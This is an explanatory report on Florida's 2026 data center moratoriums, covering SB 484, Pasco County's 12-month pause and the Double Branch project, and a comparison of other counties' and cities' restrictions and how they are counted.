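# Florida's local data center moratoriums and Byron Donalds's opposition to a statewide one

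## What is a large data center, and who decides whether one is built in Florida?

In 2026, many Florida counties and cities paused or restricted large data centers, buildings whose computers run artificial intelligence (AI) and other online services. On July 14, Pasco County, north of Tampa, adopted a 12-month moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. Ten days later, Byron Donalds, a congressman who was then the Republican front-runner for governor, said he opposed a statewide moratorium but backed local and state rules. He won the November election and is now governor-elect.

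Florida law defines a data center as a facility that mainly contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. It may stand alone or take up part of a larger building. The definition comes from SB 484, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026). Besides its computers, called servers, a data center needs power equipment with backup supplies, cooling systems and physical security. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which committee staff wrote while the bill was pending, traces data centers back to the room that the US military's ENIAC computer needed in 1945. Servers replaced the large mainframe computers in such rooms in the 1990s. From the early 2000s, cloud computing let many organizations share the same equipment, and the buildings grew.

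AI has made data centers larger again. Machine learning keeps servers under heavy load almost constantly, so a building full of them needs more electricity and cooling. Florida Senate staff cited a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that world demand for data center capacity will triple by 2030, with U.S. capacity growing 20 to 25 percent a year. They also reported that sites of 100 megawatts or more held 41 percent of the world's capacity in 2025 and should hold 60 percent by 2029. Florida is a candidate for new data centers partly because older markets such as Northern Virginia, Phoenix and Dallas are short of power. The staff listed Florida among the states where electricity is still comparatively abundant.

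A megawatt (MW) is a million watts of electric power. As a rule of thumb, 50 MW serves around 30,000 to 50,000 homes, according to Putterman (2026), *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers*, a piece for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact. The Senate staff's figures of about 75,000 homes for 100 MW and 500,000 for a 650 MW site are consistent with that ratio. For comparison, Orange County, which contains Orlando, has about 557,000 households. The homes-per-megawatt figures assume that a data center draws its full power all the time, but one typically runs at about two-thirds of capacity, according to Sergent (2026), *Mapped*, an Axios analysis.

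SB 484 defines a "large-scale data center" as a single location that has a data center on it and an expected monthly peak load of at least 50 MW, measured as the highest average over any 15 minutes. Tenants sharing a site are counted together. For electricity and planning, the law uses a broader term, "large load customer", which covers any customer that meets the same threshold, such as a large enough factory. "Hyperscale", the word most often heard at public meetings, is an industry term with no legal force in Florida and no agreed minimum. Senate staff found sources that set the minimum anywhere from 40 to 100 MW, with the biggest sites reaching a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more.

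### What Florida has, and what developers propose

Florida already has plenty of data centers, and few people have objected to them. The Pew Research Center (2026), using a directory from February, listed 120 in operation and 8 planned, compared with 398 in operation and 287 planned in Virginia. In August, *The state of data centers in Miami* (Brugal, 2026) reported that about 27 of Florida's are in the Miami area. Many are easy to miss. WFSU's *Proposals for massive data centers are popping across Florida* (2026) describes servers on one floor of an office building or inside a warehouse. The Senate staff classify a data center as small if it draws 1 to 5 MW and covers 5,000 to 20,000 square feet. Developers want to build a hyperscale project in Fort Meade, a city in Polk County, that would cover 4.4 million square feet.

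Counts vary widely between trackers. Cleanview's *Data centers in Florida* (2026), the state page of a market intelligence company, showed only 17 operating on November 15. Cleanview counts buildings and pays less attention to small sites, while some directories count each operator's rooms separately. Local definitions can also make residents less likely to hear about a project. Brugal reported that people living near Iron Mountain's site in the Westview neighborhood heard little about it beforehand because the county code classed it as a "telecommunications hub".

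No hyperscale data center was open in Florida when Putterman checked in August 2026, and evidence from mid-November suggests that none had opened by then. Cleanview listed two data centers under construction at that time, Iron Mountain's in Miami-Dade County and a landing station for undersea cables in Palm Coast, but neither looks like a hyperscale campus. *Proposed Auburndale data center draws scrutiny over power demand, water use* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that a hyperscale center in Auburndale, also in Polk County, was still only a proposal on November 10, when hundreds of people filled a public workshop to question its developers. In August, Brugal had found only one approved hyperscale project in the state, and it faced two lawsuits and a recall campaign.

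Florida's planned data centers would use far more power than its existing ones. Sergent used Cleanview's August records to put the state's current capacity at 51.2 MW. The true total is higher because the records leave out many small sites, but all the operating centers in them together barely equal one large-scale data center under SB 484. The eight centers that Cleanview expected after 2026 would add more than 100 times as much capacity, an average of more than 600 MW each. At the Senate staff's ratio, the power they would use at full capacity could serve nearly four million homes, in a state with about nine million households.

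Sergent thought it unlikely that developers would build all of the more than 3,000 data centers on Cleanview's national list. They had already canceled 45 of them, and about 450 had no completion date. Florida's local governments are therefore making rules for a kind of building the state does not yet have, based on proposals that may never be built.

### One project, several gatekeepers

Authority over data centers in Florida is divided among several public bodies. Counties and cities control how land is used, regional water districts control water withdrawals, and either a state commission or a local board controls the terms on which a utility sells power. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to build a 100 MW data center on pasture in an unincorporated area, meaning land outside any city.

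The developer has to start with the county, which applies two sets of rules. The comprehensive plan is the county's long-range plan for growth, and the land development regulations are the zoning and building rules that carry out the plan and must agree with it. If these rules reserve the pasture for farming, the developer must ask the elected county commissioners to change them, and the commissioners can decline. The county has much less discretion to refuse if the rules already allow a data center there. A moratorium pauses this process, so the county does not accept or approve the application while it lasts, whatever the project's merits.

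Inside city limits, the city makes the same decisions. Fort Meade's city commission approved a development agreement for its project in April 2026. Alex Kelly, the state's commerce secretary, called the project "fundamentally flawed" only after the approval (Turner, 2026, *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*).

The most effective ways to cool a data center consume water. A developer who plans to pump it from wells or a lake needs a consumptive use permit, which is state permission to withdraw a set amount of water for a set period of up to 20 years. Five water management districts issue nearly all of these permits. The applicant must show that the use is reasonable and beneficial, will not interfere with any existing legal use, and is consistent with the public interest. An applicant who shows all this is entitled to the permit, except that under SB 484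 a district may not grant water to a large-scale data center for a use that local zoning and the comprehensive plan prohibit. A county's refusal can therefore block the water permit too, but a water permit does not give the developer the right to build.

The terms for buying electricity depend on which utility's territory the pasture is in. Florida has four investor-owned electric utilities: Florida Power & Light, Duke Energy Florida, Tampa Electric and the small Florida Public Utilities. Together they serve about 75 percent of the population, by Putterman's figures. The state's Public Service Commission (PSC) approves their tariffs, which set prices and conditions for each class of customer. At 100 MW, the project would be a large load customer and would buy power under the special tariff that SB 484 requires for that class.

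If the pasture is instead in the territory of a rural cooperative or a city-owned utility, such as Jacksonville's, Orlando's or Gainesville's, a local board sets the prices and SB 484's tariff rules do not apply. The PSC has some authority over these utilities, including over their territorial boundaries and rate structures, but it does not decide how much money they raise.

When the PSC approves a tariff, it sets the terms for every customer of that size. It does not decide whether a particular data center is built, and Florida law requires investor-owned utilities to provide adequate service to their customers. The practical obstacle may be time. Senate staff noted that companies can build data centers much faster than utilities can get new power plants approved, built and connected to the grid.

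A developer could seek several of these approvals at once, but would still need building permits before starting work. Of the bodies involved, the elected county or city commission has the most freedom to refuse a project, and it usually decides first. That is why opponents of data centers in Florida have gone to county and city meetings, and why a moratorium is so effective at that level.

### How SB 484 came about

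The state law began with Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican more skeptical of AI than many in his party. On December 4, 2025, he proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for consumers and limits on data centers. *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025), a press release from the Florida Governor's Press Office, lists those limits. Utilities could not charge residents more to support hyperscale development, and large technology companies would get no taxpayer subsidies. Local governments could prohibit data centers. The state would keep them off agricultural land, require setbacks and planted buffers, and review their noise.

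Senator Bryan Avila, a Republican from Miami Springs, filed the data center bill on January 9, 2026. He told a Senate committee that he wanted to spare Floridians the "dramatic increases" in electricity costs that he said Virginia customers had seen. Business lobbyists objected that the state was singling out data centers for permits that other large industrial users did not need.

Hardly any legislators voted against the bill in its first two months. It won three unanimous committee votes, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 on February 26, according to the bill history in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* (2026). The House replaced the whole text on March 11 and passed its own version 92–16. The Senate accepted that version 31–6 two days later.

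According to the Florida Senate's *House Message Summary* (2026), the House removed a ban on nondisclosure agreements between public agencies and data center developers, dropped a requirement that the PSC write formal rules for large customers, made a list of financial safeguards optional, and added an independent study. The enacted law also omits several of DeSantis's December proposals, including the ban on building on agricultural land, the setbacks and buffers, the noise reviews, and the ban on subsidies. DeSantis called the measure "watered down" but also "a pretty strong first step", and signed it on May 7 in Lakeland. The companion AI Bill of Rights failed in the House, whose speaker, Daniel Perez, held that such protections were a matter for the federal government.

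SB 484, now chapter 2026-65 of the Laws of Florida, preserves local planning authority over large load customers. It requires electricity tariffs meant to make those customers pay their own costs, and it bars utilities from serving large customers tied to certain foreign countries. For large-scale data centers, it sets special water-permit rules and limits how long developers' plans can stay confidential. It also orders the study.

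The clause on local authority and the definition of a large-scale data center took effect when DeSantis signed the bill, and the other parts took effect on July 1, 2026. The investor-owned utilities then had until October 1 to file their new tariffs with the PSC.

The study will take longest. The Legislature's research office, the Office of Program Policy Analysis and Government Accountability, must hire outside researchers to examine how large-scale data centers affect local economies and tax revenue, land and water, electricity use and rates, and public health and safety. The researchers must also recommend where such centers should go and how to reduce their harm. Their report is due on July 1, 2027, so the counties and cities that acted in 2026 did so without it.

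## What did Pasco County adopt in July 2026?

On July 14, 2026, Pasco County's commissioners voted unanimously to stop taking applications for new data centers for 12 months. The ordinance applies to unincorporated Pasco and is retroactive to May 27, the day the county first advertised a hearing on it. It exempts only data centers of no more than 2.5 MW that meet certain conditions. Cotey reported these terms in *Pasco unanimously adopts moratorium on data centers* for the local newspaper Tampa Bay Beacons.

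Pasco had no large data centers at the time, and none were under construction or seeking approval, Cotey reported in *No data centers yet*. The county's planning director, David Engel, had received a few inquiries. One developer had put a site under contract. His 19.9 MW project, at a development called Double Branch, is the only one officials have named as blocked.

### Which vote made it law

Engel traced the idea to about February, when Commissioner Jack Mariano, the board's chairman, contacted him from Washington to say that data centers "were the talk of the town". Engel replied that the county should start addressing the subject. A "deluge" of emails from residents then sped up the process, according to Cotey in *Pasco hits pause on data centers*. On June 2 the commissioners voted unanimously to pursue a 12-month pause, but that vote did not change any rules.

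On June 11 in Dade City, the planning commission, which advises the county commissioners, recommended adopting the draft ordinance after three and a half hours in front of a standing-room crowd. Some outlets reported this recommendation as the county's decision. In *A one-year moratorium is placed on data centers in Pasco County*, a story for the public radio station WUSF, Newborn (2026) counted Pasco among the counties "enacting a moratorium". A television report, Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County commissioners vote to move forward with data center moratorium*, attributed the vote to the county commissioners, who had not yet held a hearing. WUSF also ran its story under a more accurate headline, *A one-year moratorium may be coming for data centers in Pasco County* (2026).

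The county commissioners held their first hearing on June 16 in New Port Richey. They did not vote that day because they had to hold two hearings, as Cotey (2026) explained in *Data center moratorium stays on track*. An Axios preview, *Pasco County weighs moratorium on AI data centers*, had told readers to expect a vote at the first. The commissioners passed the moratorium into law by roll-call vote at the second hearing, on July 14 in Dade City. The outcome was expected by then, and Mariano joked that the audience could "wave in support" instead of using their three minutes each, but nearly two dozen people still spoke.

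### What the ordinance stops

The ordinance freezes building permits, rezonings and site plans for data centers. The June draft also froze amendments to the comprehensive plan, according to *Pasco County moves closer to data center moratorium* (Vick, The Laker/Lutz News, 2026). Freezing every stage matters because otherwise a developer could spend the year getting the slow early approvals and be ready to build when the pause ended.

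The June draft covered data centers and "other large load customers", such as big factories. It did not cover server rooms incidental to a site's main use, such as one in a hospital. The county's pause does not apply in cities, and one of them, Zephyrhills, was considering its own in June.

Because the moratorium is backdated to May 27, developers could not get in under the old rules by rushing to apply during the seven weeks between the first advertisement and the final vote. Engel told the planning commission on June 11 that the county had no active data center application, so the provision may never have affected anyone.

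Engel maintained throughout that Pasco did not permit data centers of any size, even without a moratorium. The county's land development code did not list them as a use in any zoning district and had no standards for them, and staff treated the omission as a prohibition. But a landowner could argue that a data center is just another industrial use, which is roughly what happened at Double Branch. Anyone could also ask the commissioners for a rezoning. The ordinance settles the dispute over the code for a year and stops new rezoning requests from reaching the commissioners during that time.

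Both commissions worried about loopholes. At the June 16 hearing, Commissioner Lisa Yeager asked whether someone could get a project through by calling it a "data hub" or a colocation facility, a building where several companies rent space for their own servers. The county attorney, Jeffrey Steinsnyder, answered that the ordinance would block any project that met its definition, whatever the project was called.

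### The exemption and the Double Branch project

Engel had wanted some flexibility from the start, citing Speros, a 775-acre research campus in Land O' Lakes whose biotech operations will need on-site computing. County staff had talked with Speros for three years about a data center that would serve only the campus. A pause without exceptions could have delayed that data center along with the hyperscale projects that residents feared.

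The June draft therefore let the commissioners approve a development agreement, a contract setting a project's terms, if they judged a data center to be a public necessity. The project had to meet conditions on water, energy, noise and other matters, and it could not be a large load customer. Read literally, that allowed any size under 50 MW. Commissioner Seth Weightman told staff that this sounded "a little loose." The commissioners also found a later ceiling of 10 MW too high, and on July 14 they agreed to lower it to 2.5 MW and to add the disposal of electronic waste to the conditions.

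Engel told the planning commission on June 11 that the people he had consulted put the dividing line at about 20 MW, because a center of that size can use a condenser cooling system that needs less water. The final ceiling of 2.5 MW is an eighth of that. By PolitiFact's rule of thumb, 2.5 MW would power about 1,500 to 2,500 homes, and it falls in the middle of the range that Florida Senate staff class as small. It is unclear whether it would be enough for a campus the size of Speros.

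From what Vick and Cotey reported, a data center below 2.5 MW still needs an agreement with Pasco County and has to meet the conditions. The only automatic exception in their accounts is for incidental server rooms. Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026), which compares ten local moratoriums in Florida, lists 2.5 MW as Pasco's "electrical power threshold", which is easy to misread as meaning that anything smaller can go ahead.

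Double Branch, a 965-acre development near Interstate 75 and State Road 52, shows how the limit works in practice. Plans for the development include apartments, hotels, offices, shops and industry. In 2025 Cushman & Wakefield's real estate brochure, *Your Gateway to the Future of Logistics*, advertised up to 200 acres there as a "data center site". It listed light and heavy industrial zoning, 2.5 MW of power available immediately and a 50 MW facility due that summer. *Double Branch Super Park*, a fact sheet from the Pasco Economic Development Council, instead recommends the site for life sciences, advanced manufacturing and logistics.

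David Miltenberger, the founder of Stellaris Data Centers, planned a 200,000-square-foot data center at Double Branch that would draw 19.9 MW. He had spent three months negotiating a contract for the site and was shocked to learn of the moratorium, according to The Laker/Lutz News' *Pasco County leaders recommend moratorium on data centers* (2026). He had assumed the development's zoning allowed a data center because it allowed industrial uses, but Engel told the planning commission that the zoning did not allow one. If Miltenberger applied for a permit the next day, Engel said, the county would refuse it "because it is a data center".

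Miltenberger asked the county to follow the state, which he said had already put "a ban on 50 megawatts or more". He did not ask it to drop the moratorium. He was wrong about the ban, because SB 484 sets special terms for customers of that size but does not ban them. He also suggested that the county require data centers to be within 1,000 feet of an electrical substation, so that they would not spring up in "random places". Double Branch has a substation on its site plan. He said his project had no neighbors and would bring the county $3 million a year in tax revenue. Mike Fasano, the county's tax collector, told Axios, speaking about data centers in general, that any revenue from a large one had to be weighed against the risk that its demand for power would raise consumers' costs.

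On June 16 Miltenberger made a narrower request. He proposed exempting data centers under 50 MW that use less than a million gallons of water a year, or else letting his own go ahead as a pilot project under tight county control. On June 11 he had estimated that his data center would use about 300,000 gallons of drinking water a year, and about 10 million gallons in total including reclaimed water. That total would have exceeded his proposed limit, unless the limit excluded reclaimed water. On June 16 he said his contractor had confirmed a closed-loop system, which recirculates its coolant, so the data center would use no local water for cooling and 200,000 gallons a year for restrooms.

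Residents talked over him. They asked where the cooling chemicals would go and how often the operator would flush the loop, and some suspected that a small center was a first step toward a big one. Cotey described those questions as unanswered, and they were reasonable because the cooling design had just changed.

Size alone ruled out the project. At 19.9 MW, it was nearly eight times the final limit and about twice the earlier limit of 10 MW, so the last-minute tightening did not change the outcome. Only the loose June wording would have let the commissioners consider an agreement. Miltenberger also had no application on file from before May 27. "The proposal over at Double Branch is inside this moratorium and cannot proceed," Engel said on July 14. The project could return if the county's permanent rules allow data centers of that size.

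### What residents asked for, and what the year is for

Almost everyone who spoke at the hearings supported the pause, and many thought it was too short. Cindy Skarda, of the town of San Antonio, asked for a permanent ban. In June she had pointed out that she was under a drought order not to water her lawn while the county considered "massive data centers". Angela Rene Camenzuli asked for three to five years. She said that someone had "aggressively" approached her family about selling their 100-acre farm for an AI data center, and that a longer pause would hold off such buyers. Jeff Roberts, a retired portfolio manager for U.S. Central Command, thought the worldwide "land rush" for hyperscale sites might take three to five years to settle and wanted Pasco to wait until it did.

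Others asked for conditions. Marilyn Holleran, who leads the county chapter of the Democratic Environmental Caucus of Florida, wanted developers to use renewable energy, assess their effect on the climate and report their carbon emissions every year. Doris Carroll, a nurse, asked for a formal health impact assessment before any approval. David Hammond of Wesley Chapel argued that developers needed the county's land, power and water, so the county could dictate terms. He suggested putting data centers in an industrial area surrounded by hundreds of acres of trees and making them supply their own clean power.

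Steinsnyder steered the commissioners away from a permanent ban, which he thought was legally riskier than a pause of reasonable length. He told them the moratorium could last only a year at first, but they could extend it in increments.

Officials presented the year as time for research. The county administrator, Mike Carballa, cited concerns about electricity, water, noise and light. Engel wanted to separate smaller data centers that support local business from hyperscale complexes that strain resources and add few local jobs. Weightman had pressed staff about loopholes but was not hostile to the industry. In Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County considers one-year moratorium on data centers amid growing community concerns*, he called data centers "just a piece of our infrastructure".

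Staff gave the planning commission four subjects to study: whether data centers are compatible with the land around them, how they affect utilities and the environment, which practices have worked elsewhere, and whether the county needs standards to regulate or prohibit them. Engel said his department would then draft an ordinance "to regulate and/or prohibit data centers", so a ban was still possible as of June.

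The county's instructions to its consultant lean toward regulation. Pasco County's *Scope of Work* (2026) calls for a staff report to help develop "standards to regulate data centers as a use" in unincorporated Pasco. County staff write the report, and the consultant supplies research, comments on two drafts and attends four public meetings. The research is to include, where possible, three to five academic articles on each of 13 topics, such as fire hazards, property values and the mix of contract and full-time jobs. The county asks for articles "published no less than 10 years ago", presumably meaning "no more than", since the literal wording would exclude everything written about the AI boom.

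Pasco County's *Data Centers Report* (2026), an outline of the study, lists planned case studies from Florida and nine other areas, including Virginia, the largest market, and Maine. Staff are to examine three counties from each area, looking for failures as well as good practice. They also plan to consult the regional water agencies, the owners of industrial parks and three power suppliers: Tampa Electric, Duke Energy and the Withlacoochee River Electric Cooperative. The cooperative is outside SB 484's tariff rules, so its terms for a data center could differ from those of the other two suppliers.

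The consultant's articles were due on July 31, 2026, and its comments on the drafts were due on September 30. As of early December, there was no public sign of a finished report, draft rules or an extension of the moratorium. The last deadline, for the consultant's expert opinion and the public meetings, is May 31, 2027. If the 12 months run from the backdated start, the moratorium will expire four days before that deadline. If they run from the July vote, the county will have about six weeks after the deadline, roughly as long as the commissioners took in 2026 to get from their first vote to a final ordinance. The state's study of large-scale data centers is not due until July 1, 2027. Unless staff draft the permanent rules while the research is under way, the commissioners will probably need to extend the moratorium.

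## How many Florida communities have restricted data centers, and how do their rules differ?

By early December 2026, at least 18 of Florida's 67 counties had adopted a moratorium or ban on data centers, as had the city of Lakeland and, it appears, the city of Ormond Beach. This count, compiled from individual local votes, is a minimum because several other places had begun the process by September and may since have finished it. It includes only halts that commissioners have formally adopted, so it excludes Alachua County, where officials say ordinary land-use rules already keep large data centers out.

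The evidence is strongest for 12 of the 18 counties, where a signed ordinance or a news report documents a specific decision: Citrus, Clay, DeSoto, Hernando, Lake, Leon, Martin, Nassau, Orange, Palm Beach, Pasco and Sarasota. Jackson, Wakulla and Walton counties also passed measures by June, though accounts differ on what kind. The count for Bay, Holmes and Miami-Dade relies on Palm Beach County's August staff report comparing moratoriums elsewhere. *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall* (Casale, 2026) also lists Manatee County among those that had paused proposals, which would bring the total to 19.

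### How the restrictions spread

Citrus County, north of Tampa, was one of the earliest to adopt a pause. Its commissioners approved it in May after a possible data center near Lecanto was announced, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Hernando County leaders move forward with moratorium regulations for data centers*. Nassau County, on the Georgia border, passed a yearlong moratorium in early June. On June 23, commissioners in Clay, Hernando and Lake counties voted for 12-month pauses, and Clay County (2026) signed its ordinance that month.

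Three more counties acted in July: Pasco, Sarasota and DeSoto. DeSoto adopted a one-year pause on July 28, according to Suncoast Searchlight, a local news outlet. Lakeland's city commission approved a one-year moratorium on August 3 by 4–3, the closest of these votes, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

Palm Beach County, one of the state's largest, then joined the communities restricting data centers. Its commissioners unanimously approved a moratorium on September 24 and gave their staff a year to write rules (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium on new hyperscale AI data*). Leon County, which contains the state capital, adopted an 18-month pause on October 13 (Harter, 2026, *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*). Two weeks later, Martin County's commissioners voted 4–0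 for a one-year pause (Sutton, 2026, *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development*).

The most recent restriction is Orange County's 12-month moratorium, reported on December 2 in *Orange County approves 12-month moratorium on data centers* (Schueler, 2026). The county had been planning it since at least mid-September, when *Orange County plans a moratorium on AI data centers* (Pedersen, 2026) described it as on track. Orange, Miami-Dade and Palm Beach, which are three of Florida's five most populous counties, have now restricted data centers. Hillsborough, another of the five, voted unanimously on August 5 to take the first steps toward a moratorium, according to *Hillsborough latest locality to take up ban on data centers* (Llovio, 2026).

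Some of these governments acted in response to a particular project, while others acted before one was proposed. Lakeland's moratorium grew out of an uproar over Project Swan, a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center on the west side of the city. Palm Beach County's came after a developer working under the name Project Tango requested 600 MW of power. In Hernando, Commissioner John Allocco wanted time to study possible rules before anyone proposed a project.

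### Why published counts disagree

In July, Pasco County staff told commissioners that 25 other counties and two other cities were considering or enacting similar halts or had already enacted them, Cotey reported. The Associated Press reported the same month that more than 20 counties and municipalities had voted to reject major data centers. The Pasco figure is larger partly because it includes places that were only considering a halt. The votes counted by the Associated Press may not all have been final votes on a moratorium.

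Other counts are lower. On August 24, *Hendry expected to halt data center proposals until it updates code* (Kelley, 2026) referred to "the dozen local governments" that had paused data centers, but the votes known by then add up to about 16. Palm Beach County's table from the same month has ten entries, but county staff presented it only as a selection.

A local moratorium usually needs two votes, and news reports often treat the first as the decision, which causes much of the confusion. Brutus (2026), in *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data*, reported on August 27 that Palm Beach's commissioners had voted 7–0 "to enact" a moratorium, but the same article said a second hearing and possible adoption would take place on September 24. In mid-June, Jax Today (2026) listed Pasco among the counties that had passed a measure, a month before Pasco did.

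The total above excludes Zephyrhills, in Pasco County, because it is unclear how the city council voted at its second and final reading, which was due on June 22. The June 12 story in which Newborn counted Pasco too early also included Zephyrhills.

Official documents have the same problem. In August, Palm Beach County's staff listed Leon County's moratorium as adopted, two months before Leon's commissioners approved it. *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium* (Safuto, 2026) reported that Hernando County's commissioners approved the pause 4–0 on June 23. But a letter in the files of Putnam County (2026) listed Hernando as having taken only a first vote, and Tampa Bay 28 had expected the final vote in early July. The website of Hernando County's clerk lists the measure as *Ordinance No. 2026-15* (Hernando County, 2026), which suggests that it became law.

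Some news coverage also mistakenly calls temporary moratoriums bans. NewsRadio WFLA's *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day* (2026) covered votes in Clay, Hernando and Lake counties, all for temporary pauses. It said Wakulla and Jackson counties had permanent bans. WLRN's *Amid environmental concerns, some Florida counties are banning AI data centers* (2026) likewise described Jackson's vote as a ban, but Palm Beach County's staff recorded a one-year moratorium there. Jax Today grouped Wakulla's measure with Nassau County's yearlong one. Wakulla and Jackson both restricted data centers, but whether either did so permanently is uncertain.

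### Ten measures compared

The table gives the terms of ten measures in order of their 2026 votes, with Lake placed by its October extension. County measures generally cover unincorporated land, and city measures cover land inside the city. North Port, a city in Sarasota County, is the only one of the ten without a confirmed final vote. Its commission passed an 18-month moratorium on first reading on August 31 (Doleatto, 2026, *North Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium*). Lake's end date comes from WFTV's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026), and the Citrus exemption comes from Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*.

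| Place | Vote and status | Length | Data centers covered | Pending applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus County | May; adopted | 1 year | No minimum size | Holder Industrial Park rezoning exempt | Tampa Bay 28; Palm Beach County |
| Clay County | June; adopted | 1 year | No minimum size | Unclear | Clay County; Palm Beach County |
| Hernando County | June 23, 4–0; adopted | 1 year | Large-scale | No project proposed as of late May | Safuto; Tampa Bay 28 |
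| DeSoto County | July 28; adopted | 1 year | Unclear | Rezoning for an 800-acre project exempt | Suncoast Searchlight |
| Lakeland | August 3, 4–3; adopted | 1 year | 50 MW or more, plus other businesses that size | Review stops | LkldNow |
| North Port | August 31, 4–1; first vote only | 18 months | No minimum size reported | Review continues, but no final approval | Doleatto |
| Palm Beach County | September 24, unanimous; adopted | Up to 1 year | 50 MW or more | Complete applications continue; others stop | Dorsainvil; Palm Beach County |
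| Leon County | October 13, unanimous; adopted | 18 months | 50 MW or more | Pause is on new applications | Harter; Palm Beach County |
| Lake County | October; extended | Through June 2027 | Large-scale | Unclear | WFTV; NewsRadio WFLA |
| Orange County | Reported December 2; adopted | 12 months | Unclear | Unclear | Schueler |

The pauses usually last a year, but some exceptions are not in the table. Palm Beach County's staff listed Bay County's pause as lasting six months and Miami-Dade's as lasting until the county adopts data center rules. Palm Beach County's own pause ends after a year or when its new rules take effect, whichever comes first.

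One-year pauses that began in May or June 2026 will expire before the state's study is due in July 2027, unless commissioners extend them. Leon County's pause should last until about April 2028, which would give its staff roughly nine months to use the findings.

The pauses differ in the size of project they cover. Leon, Holmes and Walton counties set the threshold at 50 MW, the figure in SB 484, while Bay sets it at 5 MW. Citrus, Clay, Jackson, Nassau and Miami-Dade set no power threshold, so their pauses apply to anything that meets the local definition of a data center. The 19.9 MW project that Pasco blocked at Double Branch would fall below Leon's threshold, though it would still need whatever zoning Leon requires.

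Lakeland's officials chose the higher figure for a practical reason. One of them, Davis, told commissioners in June that City Hall itself probably had a data center for its computer equipment (WUSF, 2026). Davis suggested using the state's 50 MW definition and, out of fairness, including any other business that would use that much power. Lakeland had no data center or other customer that large.

A threshold also gives developers a reason to split a project into smaller pieces. To prevent this, Palm Beach County measures expected demand across a whole site instead of parcel by parcel. Its definition, which repeats the state's, does not combine demand from one owner's separate locations.

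### What each kind of restriction stops

For 18 months, Leon County will not take new applications for large-scale data centers. After that, developers can apply under whatever rules the county has by then. Smaller data centers remain subject to the ordinary rules during the pause.

Citrus County's moratorium does not apply to a pending request to rezone the Holder Industrial Park, according to county attorneys, because the owner filed it before commissioners began discussing a moratorium. It was not certain that the site would hold a data center, and the request still had to go to the planning commission in June and to county commissioners in July. But residents who had opposed the site could not rely on the moratorium to stop it.

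DeSoto County's pause also restricts future proposals more than the current one. It exempts the rezoning applications for an 800-acre project by the developer DCIP Group, which plans to run its data center on natural gas instead of power from the grid.

Under terms that Palm Beach County staff drafted in August, the county's moratorium stops a pending application unless the county had already deemed it "sufficient", meaning complete enough to review. A sufficient application can continue under the old rules, though the county may attach conditions to protect public health and safety. Staff estimated that the moratorium would keep about two businesses a year from applying.

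North Port spent much of a nearly seven-hour hearing trying to find a compromise. North Port Holdings 300 had applied to build about 896,000 square feet of data center buildings north of Interstate 75. Under the draft moratorium, city staff could keep reviewing the application and the company could correct its deficiencies, but the city could not grant final approval for 18 months. City attorney Michael Fuino warned that stopping the review altogether could invite a lawsuit, because applicants ordinarily get a chance to fix the problems that staff find.

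Commissioner Demetrius Petrow cast the only no vote because he wanted to halt the application completely. Most of the hundreds of attendees also opposed the project, but a few did not. One speaker pointed out that a data center adds a lot to the tax base without adding many residents who need services. Another said that the city had marked the site for employment since 2002, and that nothing in the application showed the project to be "hyperscale" or dangerous.

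The final vote was due on September 22, and its outcome is unclear. If commissioners adopted the draft, the company could have a fully reviewed application ready when the moratorium ends. This would put it ahead of developers who have to start from the beginning, although new rules could still change what the city allows.

Alachua County, which contains Gainesville, relies on its existing rules. It told residents that its zoning districts do not list large-scale data centers as a use. The county can allow an unlisted use if it is similar to a listed one, but officials concluded that these data centers are not similar to any listed use, given their size, intensity, operating hours, traffic and demands on public services. Pasco's planning director argued similarly.

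Unlike a moratorium, Alachua's position has no expiration date. A developer would have to persuade the county to amend both its comprehensive plan and its land development code. The plan amendment alone requires a planning commission hearing, a county commission hearing before the proposal goes to state agencies, and another county commission hearing after they review it. But a developer can start that process at any time, whereas a moratorium like Pasco's bars the county from accepting the request. Alachua's statement covers only large-scale data centers, so it does not establish how the county would treat smaller ones.

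Brevard County, on the Atlantic coast, has refused tax breaks for data centers. This makes projects more expensive but does not affect the zoning, so a company willing to pay its full taxes can still build there with the right approvals. SB 484 does not ban such tax breaks, so other local governments can offer them.

### Extensions, refusals and permanent rules

Most of the pauses were less than six months old in early December, and none of those with known dates had clearly lapsed or been replaced by permanent rules. Lake County extended its moratorium in late October to allow more time for writing rules. The version Lake first put into force was probably shorter than the one reported in June, because a 12-month pause adopted in the summer would have lasted until about June 2027 without an extension. Bay County's six-month pause may be the next to need a decision. If Palm Beach County's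 staff were right that Bay had adopted it by early August, it will end by early February 2027 unless commissioners act.

No county or city in this group clearly voted a moratorium down, though one changed vote would have defeated Lakeland's measure. In St. Johns County, south of Jacksonville, Commissioner Christian Whitehurst did not support a colleague's proposal in June. The letter in Putnam County's files still listed St. Johns and Levy counties as having only proposals. Hendry County's commissioners were due to consider a pause on August 25.

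Ormond Beach, on the Atlantic coast, has the clearest plan for what happens after its moratorium. City officials intend to write a permanent ban while the 18-month moratorium is in force, according to Observer Local News' *Ormond Beach to proceed with data center ban during 18-month moratorium*. Mayor Jason Leslie said residents had worried that 18 months might not be long enough, and staff assured him that it would be. Staff planned a first commission vote for October 20. A week later, they would send the rules to state agencies and Volusia County's growth management commission, and a second public hearing would follow after those bodies commented.

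Other places are leaning toward setting conditions for data centers. Palm Beach County's commissioners want rules on where the centers can go, how far they must be from homes and schools, and how much noise they can make. Companies would also have to commit to dismantling the buildings and cleaning up the site if they shut down or went bankrupt. Mayor Sara Baxter favored a task force with a member from each commissioner's district.

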